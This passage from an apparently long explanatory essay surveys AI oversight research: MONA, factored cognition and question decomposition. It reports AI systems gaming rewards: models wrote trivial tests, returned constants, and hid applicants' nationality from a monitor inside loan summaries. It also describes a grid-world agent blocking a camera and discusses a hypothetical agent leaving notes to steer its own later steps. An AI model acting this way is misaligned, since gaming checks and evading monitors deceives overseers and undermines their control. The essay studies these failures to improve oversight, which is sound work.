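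An agent trained like this can still carry out long plans. The foresight comes from the overseer, who approves of the first query because it will be useful for the tenth. Approval can come from, for example, a person's rating, a model of such ratings, or a research project that takes weeks, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. The agent can also explain why its action is a good idea, although it could use the explanation to persuade the overseer instead of informing them. The overseer must not wait to see how the action turns out and base approval on the result.

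This is Karnofsky's scheme from the first section, as Byrnes understood it. It differs from process supervision as most people use the term. Even with feedback on each step, the training algorithm can still add up the feedback across steps and credit earlier steps with later rewards. An agent trained on the sum learns to produce steps that look good and lead to a high reward at the end. Rating a chatbot's replies one at a time, and training each reply only on its own rating, is much closer to MONA.

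In theory, MONA need not reduce performance if the approval is good enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the return an optimal agent would go on to collect, and an agent at least as good as a human expert if the approval equals the return that expert would go on to collect. In the second case, the agent can pick the action at each step that would be best if the expert took over afterward, and these improvements can add up to much better performance than imitating the expert would give. Both results assume perfect training and exact approval.

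Another theorem concerns what the agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the situation it affects, from each situation to the next, and from each situation to its reward. By an established criterion, an agent deciding on an action has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the action through that thing to a reward that counts for the decision. In ordinary training, every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later situations and rewards. Under MONA, only the current rewards count, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a hack that would be rewarded at the next step, even if it could work out how.

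A model trained with MONA still gains from making the overseer think well of its current action. The theorem doesn't rule out this incentive, so MONA reduces multi-step reward hacking to the single-step kind but doesn't eliminate reward hacking. The theorem also describes only the training objective. Much of the dispute about MONA depends on what a trained model will actually pursue, which the theorem doesn't describe.

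### Between one step and all of them

Designers needn't choose between the two extremes. They can let training look $M$ steps ahead and have the overseer's approval cover everything after that:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right].$$

$M$ is the optimization horizon, written $h$ in the first section. At $M=0$ this method is essentially MONA, and when $M$ reaches the end of the run it is ordinary reinforcement learning. A smaller discount factor also shrinks distant rewards, but gradually and never quite to zero, whereas this method excludes all rewards beyond the horizon.

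Rewards beyond the horizon still affect an action indirectly. Suppose each action gets credit for its own reward and the next one. The first action's credit then depends on what the agent does second, and the third reward helped shape that second action during training. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than optimizing for the distant rewards directly, but they describe it as hard to predict.

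A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a higher return. The MONA paper gives a case in which an agent that counts one reward ends up with 91 points and an agent that counts two ends up with −91. This would happen if one path had rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other had −1, 10 and −100, since the second path looks worse after one reward and better after two. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon can stumble into a long hack whose early steps happen to be rewarded. This is why there is no theorem that MONA rules out every hack longer than its horizon.

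### Writing tests, then code

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on tasks with two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted for the first.

In the coding task, the model read a description of a small programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second copy of Gemini scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output was correct, but not on how well the tests covered the problem. Then the model wrote the program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, where they used good tests that the model never saw.

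Models from ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA models but did worse on the hidden tests. This held across ten training runs of each kind. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, one model that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, each with the list 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed. Later in ordinary training, the models settled on programs that returned a constant. On the same problem, the MONA models sorted the list. They also tried easy tests during training, but the score given to the tests didn't favour easy ones, so this never became a habit.

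The set-up encouraged the hack somewhat. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and the length penalty favored a trivial program over a correct one. The same penalty discouraged a single-step hack that MONA can't prevent, in which the program looks up each known test and returns the expected answer. Some MONA models still did this in some versions of the task.

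### Deciding on loans

In the loan task, the model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In these artificial applications, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without knowing the nationality was $0.7-0.3=0.4$. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini, read the whole summary and deducted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality, however indirect.

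The models trained the ordinary way scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's average deduction stayed below 0.002. They had found a way to pass on the information without the monitor catching it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the models' scores fell sharply. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. There were five training runs of each kind.

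An accidental change in one run suggests that the deduction did not teach the models to hide what they were doing. The team reversed the sign by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, and the models still hid it. The researchers think that Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so a hidden way of using it was easier to find than an open one. Removing the monitor from training would probably not have kept the summaries honest, because the pressure came from the reward for the decision, which ordinary training passed back to the summary.

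Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the summaries to a copy of Gemini without the training. Early on, the ordinary models' summaries swayed the untrained copy about as well as they swayed the trained model. Later, the trained model drew more from its own summaries than the copy could, so the two steps had begun to work together. By the paper's definition, the hack started closer to single-step and became multi-step.

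The main results leave out a task in which agents ended up behaving the same way under ordinary training as under MONA. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one. Long-horizon rewards create an incentive for multi-step hacks, but agents don't always learn them.

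### The camera and the horizon

The grid world is simple enough to test every horizon from 1 to 50 moves, where a horizon of 1 is MONA. Approval was based on an agent that already did the task as intended, with one box. It measured how well such an agent would do from each position.

With perfect approval, the agent needed a horizon of only one move to behave as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent often failed to get any box into the hole at short horizons, and needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, it mostly succeeded without hacking over a middle range of horizons, though it failed at shorter ones and hacked at longer ones. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at a horizon of 1 it hacked less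 than with very noisy approval.

Hacking begins at a longer horizon when the hack is harder. In a version with translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon at which hacking appeared. A larger grid lengthened both the intended route and the hack, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network and a standard training algorithm. According to their released figures, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. They also applied MONA to a network that always hacked, and the network unlearned the hack in about as much training as it takes to learn the task from scratch. This is the best evidence that MONA works through incentives, because a method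 that only kept the agent from discovering the hack couldn't have undone a hack the agent had already learned.

### What the approval may depend on

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy decide, and checking whether the decision was right. The model being trained could no longer coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions, because the frozen copy made the decisions. It learned to influence the frozen copy instead, and nationality affected the decisions again.

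Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the action would help the overseer finish the job personally | Only steps in a plan that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Steps whose use the overseer can see in advance |
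| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees and doesn't point out |
| Finishes the job in a simulator and scores the result | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Most of what ordinary training rewards |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

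The main experiments used approval of the second kind, and the frozen copy was an example of the fourth kind. The ranking rests mostly on argument, since the loan variant tested only one of the lower rows.

The completion method labels a step in a mathematical solution by whether a model can still reach the right answer from there, so its approval of a step depends on the outcome. This may not matter much for a checker that only ranks finished solutions. But if a developer trained an agent on these labels one step at a time, the agent would still be learning from outcomes indirectly.

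The alternative is to learn approval from examples. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid world. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move came from an intended run, another estimated the probability that it came from a hacked run, and approval was the first minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

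This provides little evidence about safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, as Heath acknowledges. The classifiers also learned from runs already labelled as hacks, and an overseer wouldn't have those labels in the cases MONA is meant for. Still, Heath identifies a gap in the original grid-world result, where the approval came from an agent that could already do the task properly.

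### How large a step can be

MONA does not prevent hacking within a single step, so its effectiveness depends on where designers draw the boundaries between steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately". If the steps are larger than that, the method stops working. Suppose the coding model had delivered its tests and its program together, as one step. The reward for that step would have included the share of tests passed, so writing easy tests would have raised the reward. MONA would then have reinforced easy tests just as ordinary training did, because the whole hack would have taken place within one step.

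Steps can also be too small for an overseer to judge their usefulness, as in Byrnes's example of the question to the bolt supplier. In the comments on the blog post, Shah discussed an agent that operates a computer one click at a time, and suggested grouping perhaps 100 such actions into a step. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step, to avoid silly mistakes. This slightly loosens the ban on outcomes and makes step size matter more, because the immediate result of a large step is a large part of the outcome.

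For a strong system, though, the advice is hard to follow. To know that they can evaluate a unit accurately, overseers must know how often they are fooled, and the method is meant for cases where they can't tell. Testing them on planted hacks would help with hacks that people can think of. A step must also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in one go, so the largest acceptable step shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. A weak agent might safely work for an hour between judgments, while a much stronger one might do serious harm with a single message. Farquhar and colleagues say this may be "a strong constraint with uncertain size" for systems far beyond human ability.

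The translucent boxes are a small example of the same difficulty. The safe horizon there depended on how many moves the easiest hack took, which the researchers knew because they had built the hack themselves. In a real deployment, nobody knows the easiest hack in advance, so designers can only make a low guess at its length. MONA also does not limit how many drafts an agent compares before it submits a step, and selecting among drafts when the model is used can make even a small step hard to judge.

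### Short-sighted training and far-sighted agents

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out the main objections to this kind of training in 2020, before MONA had its name. Ngo's central point is that training an agent on one step at a time needn't produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. If overseers give the best possible approval, it reflects the long-term value of each action. To predict it, the agent has to reason about long-term consequences, just as it would under ordinary training. Ngo also showed that the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable on paper. For any approval $A(s,a)$, ordinary training with the reward

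$$r(s,a)=A(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, favours exactly the same actions.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted that approval training doesn't make an agent's thinking short-sighted, but argued that it limits the effect of mistakes in the feedback. If overseers overrate one situation by 10 points, ordinary training adds up to 10 points to every action that leads there, including actions dozens of steps earlier that the overseers never thought about. Under approval training, the overseers have to misjudge each of those actions separately before training reinforces it.

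Ngo answered that they might well do so. An overseer who rates actions by predicting their outcome, and who overrates that outcome, will overrate every action leading to it, doing by hand what ordinary training does automatically.

They disagree about how an overseer judges. Ngo is right about plans that the overseer can foresee will lead to an outcome it overrates. If the overseer can't see that a step leads to such an outcome, the step gets no extra approval, and those are the plans that MONA aims to exclude. This distinction disappears once the overseer looks at actual or simulated results, as the frozen copy in the loan task confirmed five years later. Ngo had given the example of an email whose value only becomes clear when the reply arrives. Ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the email accordingly. Under MONA, the overseer has to judge the email before the reply arrives,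 so it will be wrong more often.

Another objection concerns plans that training never rewarded. A capable model might develop its own goals, through imitation or because training taught it something its designers didn't intend. While working on one step, it could reason about its situation and take an action that commits its later steps to those goals. For example, it might leave a harmless-looking note in the project files that it will read and follow the next day. MONA's objective doesn't encourage this, but it wouldn't prevent it if the note looked fine to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues credit the concern largely to Ngo and call it reasonable, though they don't think this will necessarily happen. Their experiments can't settle the question because the models had no hidden space to reason in and each task ended after two steps or a few dozen moves.

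Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that overseers can't foresee. Go experts would have rated AlphaGo's 37th move poorly, so an agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss, but argue that an agent can still surpass people by working faster, by improving on an expert at every step, or by finding a new strategy and explaining it well enough to win approval. For systems far more capable than people, they consider the added safety worth the loss. We don't know how large the loss would be in practice, because none of the three tasks contained a brilliant strategy that the agent could have missed.

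A developer who compares the two methods will nearly always see MONA earn the lower reward, since ordinary training optimizes the total and MONA doesn't. In the coding task, hidden tests showed that the lower-scoring models were better. Without such tests, a developer who chooses MONA gives up a visible gain to avoid a harm that may never show. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable. They warned that training against an imperfect monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the monitor can't detect survives.

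## Splitting a task into subtasks that are done separately

MONA limits which rewards can shape a step, but the agent still sees the whole job. In factored cognition, someone splits a question into parts, gives each part to a worker who knows little about the rest, and combines the answers. An overseer can judge each part by itself, and a worker has little chance to pursue a plan for the whole job because nobody has described that job to it.

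### The procedure and the hypothesis

Ought uses the example of someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements. The first subtasks are to make the question precise and search for papers. The next are to check, for each paper, whether the participants resembled the person asking, whether the trial was randomised, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. The last is to summarise the papers that passed. A worker who checks for randomisation needn't know who is asking or why. Ought points out that splitting a task is itself a subtask, so a system can do that part too.

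A worker whose part is still too hard can split it again, which produces a tree. If every worker above the bottom level asks five subquestions, a tree with five levels below the top needs

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}5^i=3{,}906$$

workers. At ten minutes each, that comes to 651 hours of work on a problem that nobody has thought about for more than ten minutes.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or machines can solve hard intellectual problems by splitting them into separate subtasks that make sense to somebody who has never seen the original problem. A worker on part of a physics problem might not know that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork is different, because the engineers who design a car's brakes know they are building a car.

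AI researchers took up the hypothesis because developers can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but hardly any of what a person does in ten years. If many small, human-like pieces of work could together match the performance of the best systems, developers could build a very capable system from parts they had checked.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because when a small team fails, a larger tree of subtasks or a better way of splitting the task might have worked. Stronger evidence against it would be a kind of problem that one person can solve given enough time, but that practised teams stop getting better at no matter how many short-term workers they add. The hardest exercise in an advanced textbook might be such a problem, if solving it depends on having absorbed the whole book. Even if the hypothesis is true, splitting could be too expensive for anyone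 to use.

### Ten minutes each

Ought ran an early test with human programmers between September and November 2018. They worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to a programmer who was new to the problem. The relay ended when somebody produced the right answer.

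The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought had expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes a problem. The work was unevenly spread, though, and only 25 problems got more than five players.

The longest relay failed after 41 players had worked for ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours in total. One line of the program set a digit incorrectly, and the error remained because no player could understand the whole program and find the fault in ten minutes. Another relay came within about a hundred-millionth of the right answer. One player remembered opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

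Ought concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems of this kind. It made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and its players might have improved with practice. Relay is also an imperfect test of the hypothesis, because the players had little time but could see the original problem and everything their predecessors had written. The 41-player failure is still informative, because no player was in a position to find the fault even though each could read every line.

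### Judging an argument in pieces

Ought then moved from producing work in pieces to judging it in pieces, which is closer to what an overseer does. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a case for it using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step.

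The judges never saw the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. Simpler arguments, with quotations attached directly to the main claim, led to the right verdict 65% of the time, and Ought couldn't tell whether the extra level had helped.

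These figures overstate how well the method works. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the data. Another reasonable rule, which required 75% confidence from the median judge, was right only 55% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

Requiring every step to pass also makes the method reject good arguments. If each sound step passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, a sound $n$-step argument passes with probability $p^n$. The two-level arguments had about four steps each, so accepting 10 of 24 true ones corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 80% per step. At that rate, a sound 20-step argument would pass about 1% of the time. Ought hoped deeper trees would do better because each step would be simpler, but the pass rate per step would have to rise a lot for that to work.

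Errors in the other direction, where false claims pass, matter more for oversight. Under one of the rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by the quotations "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant childish adults, and one of the characters was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review and no short quotation could show them all. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a banned film's political message was spreading. The argument for it showed that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading and that the film was political, but the reviewer was praising its artistic treatment of history.

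The experts here built the best case they could for an assigned claim. An arguer trying to mislead could produce obfuscated arguments, in which the flaw is even harder to locate in any one step. The set-up was also favourable in one respect, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that a two-level argument could support.

### Summarising books from the bottom up

OpenAI produced the first large demonstration with a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined neighbouring summaries and passed them back to the model to summarise again, until one summary remained.

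Each round shortened the text by a factor of 5 to 10. At a factor of 7, three rounds would reduce a 130,000-token novel to about 380 tokens.

People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, either a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. The team estimated that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. Each summary was also a separate episode in training, and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another. The optimization horizon was therefore a single subtask, as in MONA, which came several years later.

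For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual subtasks had, because errors from every level accumulated. More training at the upper levels didn't fix this, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

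The tree of summaries let a reader who doubted a statement in the final summary trace it down through the lower summaries to a passage in the book, at least if it was a fairly isolated fact. It was much less help in finding omissions. Wu and colleagues give the example of a growing love or resentment that an author conveys through many small details. If each detail is too minor for its chapter summary, the theme disappears from the book's summary, and a reader can't tell from the upper levels that it is missing.

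A worker with too little context can also introduce errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model, which had not seen the rest of the chapter, wrote that this was a marriage proposal, but it was an invitation to dance. To prevent such mistakes, the team had given the model as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit. Those summaries can't help when the importance of a detail in chapter 2 of a mystery emerges only in chapter 20.

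### Repairing the part that failed

The book project split its task in a fixed way. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) instead changed the split wherever it failed. They worked at Ought on a tool that answers questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple split, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it, and tests it on papers with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer searches a record of every model call for the one that went wrong, improves or subdivides that part, and repeats the process.

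One task was to say whether a medical trial used a placebo and to describe it. The original program described the placebo correctly in 25% of test papers. The records showed that it usually failed at the first stage, by choosing a paragraph that didn't mention the placebo. The improved program asked about each paragraph separately, identified the groups in the trial and checked whether one had received a placebo. It described the placebo correctly in 65% of papers and recognised whether there was one in 98%, up from 71%. Accuracy also rose on two other tasks, from 53% to 70% for describing how well patients kept to their treatment and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about language-processing papers.

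The test sets were small, so the rise from 25% to 65% means 13 correct answers out of 20 instead of 5. A crude program that searched for words such as "placebo" recognised placebos in 94% of papers, though it could describe only 10% of them. In the treatment task, 59% of the groups had no information to find, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored higher than the original 53%.

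The records made the program easier to audit by showing that nearly all the improvement in recognising placebos came from asking about every paragraph. The search through the trial's groups, which the developers had designed to imitate their own reasoning, contributed almost nothing. An overseer who saw only the final answers, or read only the program's design, would probably have credited the wrong part.

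Reppert and colleagues thought splitting had an advantage in early 2023 because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected training on outcomes to "eventually crush" splitting in performance unless developers built better tools for it. They also cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that complicates the case for splitting. Even when models had answered all of a question's subquestions correctly, they still got the original question wrong about 40% of the time. The models often lacked the separate skill of combining correct answers.

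### One context or several

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether splitting a question makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful to what determined its answer. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and had it reason in three ways.

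- In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned in free text and then answered.
- In one-context decomposition, it wrote a subquestion, answered it, wrote the next, and so on, all in a single text that began with the original question.
- In separate-context decomposition, it wrote subquestions, and fresh copies of the model answered each one without seeing anything else. The answers came back, the model wrote further subquestions if it needed them, and finally it answered the original question from the collected list.

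One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. A fresh copy of the model that is asked only "When was the band Paramore formed?" has no information about the comparison or about which answer the user would like.

The team tested the faithfulness of the model's reasoning in three ways. They cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. They put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added misleading cues, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning, and measured the loss of accuracy. The cues were a user's suggestion of a wrong answer and a set of worked examples in which the right choice was always A.

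| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Decomposition in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Final answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when a user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

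The pattern of worked examples barely affected any of the three methods. When an answer was suggested, the question-and-answer format didn't help by itself, since one-context decomposition did worse than an ordinary chain of thought. Doing the subtasks separately cut the damage by more than half. With inserted mistakes, however, most of the increase came with the format, and separation added only a little.

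The effect on biased reasoning has a simple explanation. Write $c$ for the original prompt, including any misleading cue, $q_i$ for a subquestion and $a_i$ for its answer. When a fresh copy answers,

$$p(a_i\mid q_i,c)=p(a_i\mid q_i),$$

so whatever is in the prompt can affect the answer only through the words of the subquestion, which an overseer can read. In a single context, every answer can depend on everything above it. The cue still has two ways through with separate contexts. It can influence which subquestions the model writes, and it's in view again when the model combines the answers. That may be why the wrong suggestion still cost 9.2 points.

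This guarantee covers only the inputs to each subanswer. The fresh copy still computes its answer in a way that nobody can read, and it may have its own bias about Paramore. The results of the tests with inserted mistakes also have another possible explanation. A model that notices and corrects a planted error will keep its answer, which counts against it even though its reasoning may be faithful. A model that can't recover from an error looks more faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rely on several different tests agreeing, and acknowledge that they had no direct access to the model's real reasoning.

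Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. Nearly all of that loss came from the separation, since decomposition within a single context lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The method still beat answering from examples without any reasoning, which scored 79.7%. Some of the loss occurred because the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without its context, received no useful answer, and asked it again without rewording it.

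### What gets lost at a boundary

The equation above also explains the lost accuracy. The model answers each subquestion without seeing what the subquestion leaves out, which could be a misleading hint or a necessary fact.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in isolation. They divided mathematics problems among several calls to a model. In one version, each call saw only the previous call's output, and in the other, it also saw the original problem. The model, instructions and output length limit were the same in both. They call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax. They tested 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems from each of two sets. These were the results for four models on one set, with a pipeline of four calls.

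| Model | Sees only the previous output | Also sees the problem | Does everything in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The instructions for the first call accounted for much of the difference. They required the call to list the numerical quantities in the problem and state the question. For example, if Anna has three times as many apples as Ben and they have 48 together, the list might read "3; 48; find Anna's apples". The next call can't determine from this list whether Anna has three times as many apples as Ben or three more, or whether 48 is the total or Ben's share.

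Gemma 3's tax in a three-call pipeline was 36.5 points with an instruction of this kind. It fell to 7.0 points when Bu and colleagues also told the first call to list "every relationship stated between them", and to 4.5 when they asked for those relationships in prose instead of a list. Keeping the relationships in the list helped all nine models tested on this problem set.

The loss came from the missing content, not the shorter input. In a control on the other problem set, Bu and colleagues gave each call a copy of the problem with nearly all its words replaced by blanks, and accuracy didn't improve. Showing half of the real problem also recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

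If a designer can show the original problem to only one more call, a later call can be a better choice than an early one, even though everything later depends on the early call. In a pipeline where the information disappeared between the second and third calls, showing the problem to the third call recovered 23.5 of the 25 points of accuracy that Gemma 3 had lost. Showing it to the second call lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points, probably because that call still followed its instruction to pass on only the quantities. Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the wording of the instructions which call would lose the most, but their rule failed on new pipelines, so designers have to measure each call.

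Having several copies do each subtask and vote wouldn't repair this kind of loss, because every copy receives the same incomplete message.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model in 2023, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating their accuracy comparison. It tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions that take several steps to answer, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered directly, worked through a list of subquestions in one call, or answered each subquestion in a separate call without seeing the original question. People had checked every list, so a bad split couldn't explain a wrong answer.

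Splitting mostly helped the six smaller models, often by more than ten points compared with answering at once. Separate contexts also had an advantage over answering at once in 2023. Three stronger models lost accuracy when the calls were separate. Averaged over the six question sets, the loss compared with a direct answer was 3.7 points for GPT-5.1, 3.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason before its direct answers, so its comparison resembles the 2023 comparison with chain of thought.

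The gap was 4.2 points then, so on this evidence it has hardly narrowed. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and the 2023 model had to write its own subquestions. But having to write subquestions was a source of error, so one might have expected a clearly smaller gap without it.

Bu and colleagues found that splitting lowered scores less on newer models, by an average of 23.2 points on their three newest against 33.8 on three older ones. The loss is still large, and it depends so much on the instructions that no single figure describes it. It may nearly disappear when every call includes the original question. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports 92.3% on grade-school mathematics for a method that plans subtasks and does them in separate calls, each of which includes the question and the earlier results. An ordinary chain of thought scored 93.2% with about a sixth of the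 tokens.

Separate contexts might also help capable models in some cases by removing distractions. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that models produce shorter reasoning when a problem is surrounded by irrelevant material than when it appears alone. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) argues that there is a limit to how much reasoning a model can do in one context before interference degrades it. Splitting a task more finely than that limit requires adds the work of summarising and restarting, and may break up reasoning that needs continuity. The paper leaves open what size of subtask is best.

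Madhwal and colleagues suggest another use for splitting. A model answers a question both directly and through separate subtasks, and replies "I don't know" if the two answers differ. This caught wrong answers better than standard ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. An overseer could use separate subtasks this way to audit an answer while keeping the higher accuracy of the direct one. The audit would miss errors that lead both methods to the same wrong answer.

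It is much less clear whether separate contexts still improve faithfulness as much as they did in 2023, because both 2026 comparisons measured accuracy and consistency, not what influenced the reasoning. The benefit could have shrunk, since hiding a misleading suggestion from a model's subtasks helps less if the model's stated reasoning already shows that the suggestion influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that work tested only misleading suggestions from a user.

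The fix that Bu and colleagues recommend, showing a later call the original problem, could also undo some of the benefit. It restores the facts that the earlier message left out, along with any misleading cue. A designer could pass on the facts of the problem and remove the user's opinion about the answer, but this works only for cues that somebody has thought to look for.

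## How correct-looking steps can add up to a wrong result

In Bu and colleagues' experiments, calls failed because the previous call's message left out facts they needed. A job can also go wrong even when every part has the facts it needs and passes its own check, because some properties belong only to the combined result.

### Four people without pay

Suppose the payroll agent copies the company's 1,200 records one department at a time. On Tuesday evening it copies everyone listed in Sales, and on Wednesday evening everyone listed in Support. After each transfer, it compares the copies with the originals, and they match exactly. But on Wednesday morning, four people move from Support to Sales and four others move from Sales to Support. The first four are still in Support when the agent copies Sales and already in Sales when it copies Support, so neither transfer includes them. The agent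 copies the other four twice, and the new database accepts both copies because it files people by department.

Four people are missing from the new database and four others are entered twice, so on Friday the first group gets no pay and the second gets double. The database still has the expected 1,200 records, and if the two groups earn the same, the salary totals match too.

The company needs every employee $e$ to appear in exactly one of the batches $B_1,\dots,B_m$:

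$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[e\in B_j]=1.$$

Each check covers one batch, which is one term of this sum. A term of 0 is normal, since most people belong in some other batch, so a checker who sees one term at a time can't notice that all of them are 0. A program could look up all 1,200 employee numbers in the new database and find the eight errors within seconds, but somebody has to think of that test, and neither transfer gives anyone a reason to.

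Checking each step separately can miss a violation of a limit that applies to the total. For example, a dozen purchases can each be small enough to approve but together exceed the budget. Multi-step reward hacking also depends on steps that look acceptable individually, and people can split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless.

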